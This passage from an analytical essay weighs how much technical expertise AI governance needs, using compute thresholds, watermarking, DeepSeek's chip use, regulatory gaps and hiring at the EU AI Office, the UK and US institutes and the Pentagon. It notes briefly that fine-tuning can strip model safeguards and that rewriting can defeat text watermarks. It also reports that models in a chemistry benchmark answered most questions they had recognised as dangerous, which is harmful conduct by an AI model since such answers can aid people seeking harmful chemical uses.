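The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by the 6 × N × D rule, which is 63% of the EU's threshold. It would cross the threshold if it were trained on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, although its abilities would not change abruptly at that point.

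The formula is easy to misuse because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. The correct estimate, based on active parameters, is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Someone who used the total would get 6 × 10²⁵ and conclude that the model was at six times the threshold. Avoiding this mistake takes more than basic literacy, but anyone who can follow the technical report should catch it.

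Even a correct count of training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better training methods and better data produce more capable models from the same compute. A small model can learn from the outputs of a much larger one, and the simple estimate leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A model may also do much better when it reasons for longer before answering, which adds nothing to the training total. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while increasing the count by less than a thousandth of a percent.

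Regulators also have trouble checking the count. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) noted in *Position* that there was no method to verify whether someone was training a large model. Regulators had to rely largely on what developers told them.

The drafters may still have understood the technology. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, and by writing "presumed" the drafters acknowledged that the compute threshold is a proxy. They accepted some wrong classifications in exchange for a rule that companies could apply in advance. Technical knowledge is most useful here for deciding when the threshold needs to change.

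### Watermarking

Watermarking policy also developed faster than the technical methods. The 2023 US executive order on AI told agencies to examine techniques for labelling synthetic content, including watermarking. Reuel and colleagues found that watermarking had advanced significantly, but that detecting AI-generated content without a watermark remained difficult in every medium.

In one common method of watermarking text, the developer uses a secret key to mark half of the possible tokens as "favoured" at each step, and the model chooses favoured tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 will be favoured by chance. If a detector finds 140, the text almost certainly carries the watermark, since chance would produce that result roughly once in a hundred million tries. But if someone has another program rewrite the passage and replace three-quarters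 of the tokens, the expected count falls to about 110. Ordinary text reaches that count about one time in eleven, so a school that accused students on that basis would accuse many innocent ones.

Watermarking also does nothing about developers who don't use it, and people who download a model's weights can switch it off. A policymaker can learn all this without writing any code, so the case mostly supports Jamie B, who used it to argue that reading a few papers is enough. His argument is weaker when a company claims that its new watermark survives rewriting. Someone then has to attack the watermark and measure how often the detector fails, which takes hands-on technical skill.

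Lack of knowledge probably contributed to the enthusiasm, since Bernardi had met people who used the word but could not name a method or say how reliable it was. The executive order was worded more carefully. It called for work on the "potential development" of these techniques, so at least some of its drafters knew the techniques were not ready.

### DeepSeek and the cost of fine-tuning

In early 2025 many commentators heard that DeepSeek had trained a leading model on only about 2,000 chips, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked about having 100,000. Heim thought the result was fairly predictable and that commentators were wrong to conclude from it that compute no longer mattered, that China had won, and that export controls were pointless.

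The comparison was poor because it set the chips used for one training run against a company's whole stock. DeepSeek's figures also look unremarkable. It reported 2.788 million chip-hours for V3, or 57 days on 2,048 chips. Dividing the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by those chip-hours gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, a third of its peak 16-bit speed. This is good engineering, but well within what the hardware can do. DeepSeek also stated that the chip-hour total excludes earlier research and experiments.

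The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China with slower links, just as it had made the A800. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. The 2022 rule had allowed Nvidia to export these chips, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that chip controls cannot work and better evidence that the link condition was a mistake.

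Anyone with reading fluency could have seen most of this within a day or two of the news. Heim did not identify a law or regulation that changed because of the panic, so this is an example of a bad public argument more than a bad policy.

*Techies Wanted* describes an influential policymaker who came to favour restrictions after learning how cheap fine-tuning is. This comes closer to an actual decision, but it is a second-hand anecdote, with neither the policymaker nor the policy named. The same article mentions influential policymakers who did not understand what "open sourcing" means, or that fine-tuning can easily remove a model's safeguards. Basic literacy would have corrected these misunderstandings, but it would not have settled what to do about open models. Another policymaker could learn the same fact about fine-tuning and oppose restrictions, because it also means hospitals and small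 companies can adapt a model they could never afford to train.

### Requirements without methods

Reuel and colleagues looked for this sort of problem more systematically. They read the EU AI Act, two US documents (the 2023 executive order and the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights), and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media. They compared their requirements on data, compute, models and outputs with the methods available to researchers.

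Reuel and colleagues found gaps between what policies required and what was technically possible in all four areas. The EU wanted training data with statistical properties that would limit bias, but researchers had no agreed definition of fairness to apply. Both the EU and the US wanted developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, but no tests existed for many risks. China required recommendation services to "actively transmit positive energy" and stop negative information, but users could still get around the best techniques for controlling a model's output. The comparison does not show how common such gaps are, because it covered selected passages and did not count how many requirements were workable.

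Some of these gaps call for research that nobody has done yet. A better-informed official could not close them, but could avoid setting a deadline for something impossible. CSET describes a sensible response to a similar problem in the 2023 chip rule. Chip factories lacked the technology to calculate a processing score from a customer's design file, so the bureau required them to treat any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign and investigate further.

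There has been progress since 2024. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) followed up a month after the comparison with a list of open problems from more than 30 researchers. By May 2025, Heim was describing a proposed law on verifying where chips are, and people who brought AI chips to a Washington meeting for demonstrations. AVERI's encrypted test of a Google model also showed that an auditor can examine a model without either side revealing its secrets. But the November 2026 rule on renting still depends on what exporters know about their customers, not on chips that report their own use.

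### Limits of these cases

People remember these cases because something went wrong or nearly did. If an engineer corrected a threshold in draft, or a generalist got one right alone, there would be no public record of how it happened. The cases therefore cannot show how often technical knowledge makes a difference, or how often policies succeed without it.

These cases also make mistakes look easier to avoid than they were. Now that Nvidia has built the A800, it looks like an obvious response to the 2022 rule. Experts can also fail to foresee problems. Reuel and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 crashes. Before the crashes, engineers at the US aviation regulator had not fully understood the flight-control software and had classified it as low-risk. These engineers were specialists, though they also faced industry pressure and limited resources.

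The chip rule is the closest thing to a comparison, because the bureau wrote it twice. It worked extensively with its advisory committees on the second version. In WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, the responsible official credited one of them with a more precise definition of the processing score. Under that version, the best data-centre chip Nvidia could sell to China without a licence had less than half the A800's score. But the bureau also had another year, 43 public comments and the A800 to learn from, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the experts.

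## What think tanks and governments hire for

Job advertisements are a useful check on general career advice, although employers are often guessing too, because employers suffer when they misjudge how much technical knowledge a job needs. If they ask for too much, they overpay or leave the post empty, and if they ask for too little, they get poor work.

In 2023, Sam Clarke put the question to people hiring for AI governance work at research organisations, policy think tanks and AI companies, and talked to two others about technical work. Clarke says only that the number of employers was "small" and names two research organisations, GovAI and Rethink Priorities, whose AI governance team became IAPS. GovAI's Ben Garfinkel also gave research guidance, so the findings may lean towards GovAI's view.

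The answers differed by employer. For research posts, a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) was "definitely not necessary", but researchers had to be comfortable with probability and statistics because they would often read quantitative work. A STEM background was more useful at think tanks close to government, where staff might have to write a decision memo on chip factories or optical processors before a minister lost interest. People with some science background learn such subjects faster, while a researcher with three months to study a subject can start with much less knowledge. AI companies also wanted people to build agreement among colleagues. For those posts, Clarke lists social skills, professionalism and an understanding of how the company makes decisions, but no technical skills.

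Technologists who could handle loosely defined questions were especially scarce, and employers can't easily hand such questions to outside contractors. Clarke also found a shortage on the policy side. Every organisation wanted people who could develop concrete proposals, but few candidates could both judge whether a policy was a good idea and work out which officials would have to do what.

One reader replied that policy work depends heavily on the country, so a person could be highly qualified for it in the UK and badly underqualified in the US. This limits generalists more than technologists, because knowledge of how chips work applies equally in both countries.

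### Fellowships at GovAI and IAPS

Both of the employers Clarke named now publish their selection criteria, and technical requirements are still low. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* has up to 45 places for three months of paid work on subjects such as chip export controls and verification. IAPS expects no technical expertise. It looks mainly for good judgement, though "fluency" in the AI topics it works on is also a key part of selection. An applicant who could explain why a location check on an exported chip might fail would probably do well even if they couldn't design such a check.

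GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* has no strict degree requirement either. GovAI looks for strong reasoning, clear writing and a sense of which research directions are feasible, and it counts China studies and risk management as relevant expertise alongside computer science. Judging feasibility is difficult without technical knowledge, though. For example, a fellow who proposes a registry of all large training runs has to know whether anyone could detect an unregistered run. Applicants take a 20-minute abstract reasoning test, then a paid work test, then an interview.

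GovAI has a separate track for people who don't want to do research. Its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the roles most in demand. None of these is a technical job. This is some evidence that engineers aren't the only people the field is short of, although GovAI was advertising a programme for people who want these roles.

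Published criteria show who may apply, which can differ from who gets in. Of the four mentors IAPS features from its 2026 programme, the two who supervise work on compute and verification have master's degrees in computing subjects, the national security mentor is a lawyer, and the international governance mentor studied political science. Its featured former fellows include an engineer from Intel and a former senior official of the US Army. Eight hand-picked profiles can't show how much a degree helps an applicant. Acceptance rates could, but neither organisation's fellowship page gives them.

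Because these are also training programmes, IAPS and GovAI can accept people who know little about chips and teach them. A regulator with a legal deadline has less time to train people.

### The EU AI Office

The European AI Office enforces the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models with access to their source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, as Christoph explained in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call published in July, lists four job profiles for about 40 enforcement posts, to be filled in 2027 if the budget allows.

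| Profile | Education and experience | Knowledge of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist | No particular degree or number of years | Expertise in one or more of ten areas |
| Legal officer | Master's in law and 2 years' relevant experience, or bachelor's and 3 years' | Must know the legal problems related to AI and the AI Act |
| Operations specialist | Experience in coordination, project management or office processes | An asset |
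| Paralegal | Post-secondary diploma and 2 years' relevant experience | An asset |

The Commission is stricter about lawyers' credentials than technologists', probably because law has a standard qualification and machine learning does not. The ten technical areas include large-scale training, the security of model weights, and the chips and supply chain behind AI. They also include project management, compliance auditing and social science research on AI's effects, so some of these technology specialists might never train a model.

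A legal officer could meet the AI requirement by studying the Act closely, without learning how a model works. The Commission seems to expect technologists to supply the technical knowledge that lawyers lack, since theirs is the only profile that lists skill in "translating complex technical ideas into clear language". Staff in all profiles work in mixed teams, and lawyers and technologists investigate possible infringements together. The call does not divide the 40 posts among the profiles, so it does not show how many technologists the Commission wants per lawyer.

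The AI Office already has many technical staff. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes a Commission vice-president who put the office's total staff at more than 140. More than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, where most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a lower figure for the evaluation unit, perhaps because people had left or were counted differently. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the two units now hiring had 71 people between them in August, so another 40 would bring them to 111. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

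Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from around September 2025, explains why growth has been slow. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million. The process takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and few European AI experts want to live in Brussels. The application deadline for the lead scientific adviser passed in December 2024, and the post was still empty about nine months later. (The Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, by August 2026.)

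Some of this criticism comes from people who want tougher enforcement. Risto Uuk, one of the main critics of the delays in Transformer's reporting, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and donates to Transformer's publisher. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, was still reporting complaints about resources in October. But the salary scale and the citizenship rule are public record, and neither concerns how much machine learning a candidate knows.

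### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models but has no law to enforce. According to Transformer, it had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of whom it classed as technical. Nearly two-thirds of the staff therefore had jobs it didn't class as technical, even though the institute exists to understand what AI models can do.

The institute grew faster than the AI Office. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget, and it can pay above normal civil service rates. It also hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. Both bodies wanted similar expertise, so the institute's faster growth probably reflects money and hiring rules more than the supply of people.

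The American counterpart belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Many of its vacancies require working skill or more. NIST sought engineers and scientists to find weaknesses in AI agents, and a scientist to study AI systems in real settings. Some evaluations also required expertise outside machine learning. For a cybersecurity post, NIST wanted someone who could relate a model's hacking abilities to the tactics of real attackers, which an excellent machine learning engineer who had never studied an intrusion would struggle to do.

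Another vacancy, at NIST, was a bridge role for a computer scientist who would develop technical guidelines, negotiate over them with standards organisations and present ideas persuasively. A bachelor's degree in computer science was one way to qualify, which fits 80,000 Hours' claim that modest technical credentials can be enough in Washington.

In all of these notices, NIST cites a "severe shortage of candidates". This is one of the legal grounds on which a US agency may skip parts of the normal hiring process. NIST applies it to whole occupations, so it doesn't mean that nobody suitable applied for a particular post.

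Pay is better than in Brussels, at least before tax. NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) gives a range of $121,785 to $197,200, and the bottom of that range is slightly above the highest salary Transformer found at the AI Office. But the centre can't afford many people at these salaries. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. That would pay about 50 people at the top salary and leave nothing for computing.

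The centre had problems besides money in 2026. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its findings, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Hiring more engineers would not fix these problems, and even an excellent evaluation might go unread outside government.

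### Empty posts at the Pentagon

The US Defense Department is an example of why a shortage of staff is different from a shortage of technologists. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the department's oversight of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a Responsible AI Division whose tasks included testing and monitoring AI systems and removing policy obstacles. The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

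Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's explanation that the parent office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions" while it restructured, so the figure alone doesn't show that the Pentagon couldn't find qualified people. At least one of the ten posts was for an AI ethicist rather than an engineer. The council that coordinates this work across the department also failed to meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials had other priorities.

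The department may well be short of technologists too, but it can't say how short. In December 2023, GAO recommended that it finish defining and identifying its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in May 2026. GAO also plans to hire AI experts of its own (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*).

### Borrowed experts

Governments that can't hire enough technologists can work with outside experts. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits alongside ordinary jobs. The EU AI Office can call on a panel of 60 independent experts.

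A company can also build the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with the American centre about chemistry knowledge that could serve good or harmful purposes. The government chose chemistry and contributed knowledge of the risks, while Scale knew how to build a good evaluation. Scale tested about 30 models, which were typically right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous.

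This is a sensible division of labour, but the government still needs people who can question the result. One of the aims was to study "uplift", or how much a model helps a novice beyond what they already know. A model's accuracy doesn't measure this directly. Measuring it requires comparing novices who use the model with novices who don't. Officials should also ask who owns the company that builds the test. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

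Some offices get technical expertise through placement fellowships. TechCongress puts technologists in congressional offices for about a year, and Horizon places people in federal agencies and think tanks as well as in Congress. The fellowship usually pays the fellow, so an office that couldn't afford an engineer can get one free. However, an outside organisation helps select the fellow, and when the fellow leaves, the other staff may know little more than before. Fellows can reduce that loss by teaching their colleagues which questions to ask.

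### Technologists and generalists compared

A government without technologists has to trust what companies report, which is the best reason to employ them. Reuel and colleagues argued that governing institutions need more technical expertise to set priorities, turn them into concrete policies and enforce those policies. Generalists probably struggle most with enforcement. A lawyer can check that a developer's answer to the AI Office arrived on time and covered every question, but checking a test score in it takes someone who can rerun the test. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, so it may already face this problem.

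Many of the best technical candidates come from the companies they will be checking, so they may not be independent. The AI Office's safety unit hired one of its first members from Google, and the British institute recruited senior people from DeepMind and OpenAI. These hires know how a lab might make its results look better than they are, but they may also have friends at their former companies or hope to return. The Commission applies conflict-of-interest rules to its new posts for this reason. Hiring only generalists would avoid this problem but create a worse one, because they would depend on the companies to explain the technology.

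Generalists have the advantage in law, procedure and coalition-building. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team had more staff, as well as years of experience with competition cases, and it opened proceedings against X within months. Under the AI Act, a company can offer binding commitments to have an investigation closed, much as in competition law. An engineer can judge whether a promised safeguard would work, but someone who has negotiated such deals will notice if the company has left itself a loophole. More engineering knowledge would not have helped the bill on rented chips pass the Senate.

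Pay makes technologists harder to keep. The AI Office's new contracts initially last one year and can run for at most six, so a major enforcement case could outlast the people who began it. Turnover has some benefit, though, because an engineer's knowledge of how companies train models goes out of date quickly in a ministry, while knowledge of administrative procedure lasts much longer. A government might reasonably replace its technologists regularly and keep its lawyers, provided that someone records what the technologists found.

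One alternative to a mixed team is a person with both sets of skills, like the computer scientist NIST wanted for its negotiations. Such people reduce the need for explanation, but they are scarce, and an office that relies on one loses both kinds of expertise when that person leaves. Large regulators can avoid this by putting lawyers and technologists on the same case. A congressional office with one person working on technology can't do this, so that person should at least be able to read a technical report critically and know whom to call. Mixed teams need some shared knowledge too. A lawyer who doesn't know that the number of attempts affects a test score won't think to ask for that number, and the technologist may not see the request until after it has been sent.

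None of this hiring evidence measures how well people do the job. Advertisements show what employers hoped for, and headcounts don't show whether staff caught any mistakes. The AI Office could learn more at little cost by giving several teams, some with an evaluator and some without, the same company report containing known errors and counting how many each team finds.
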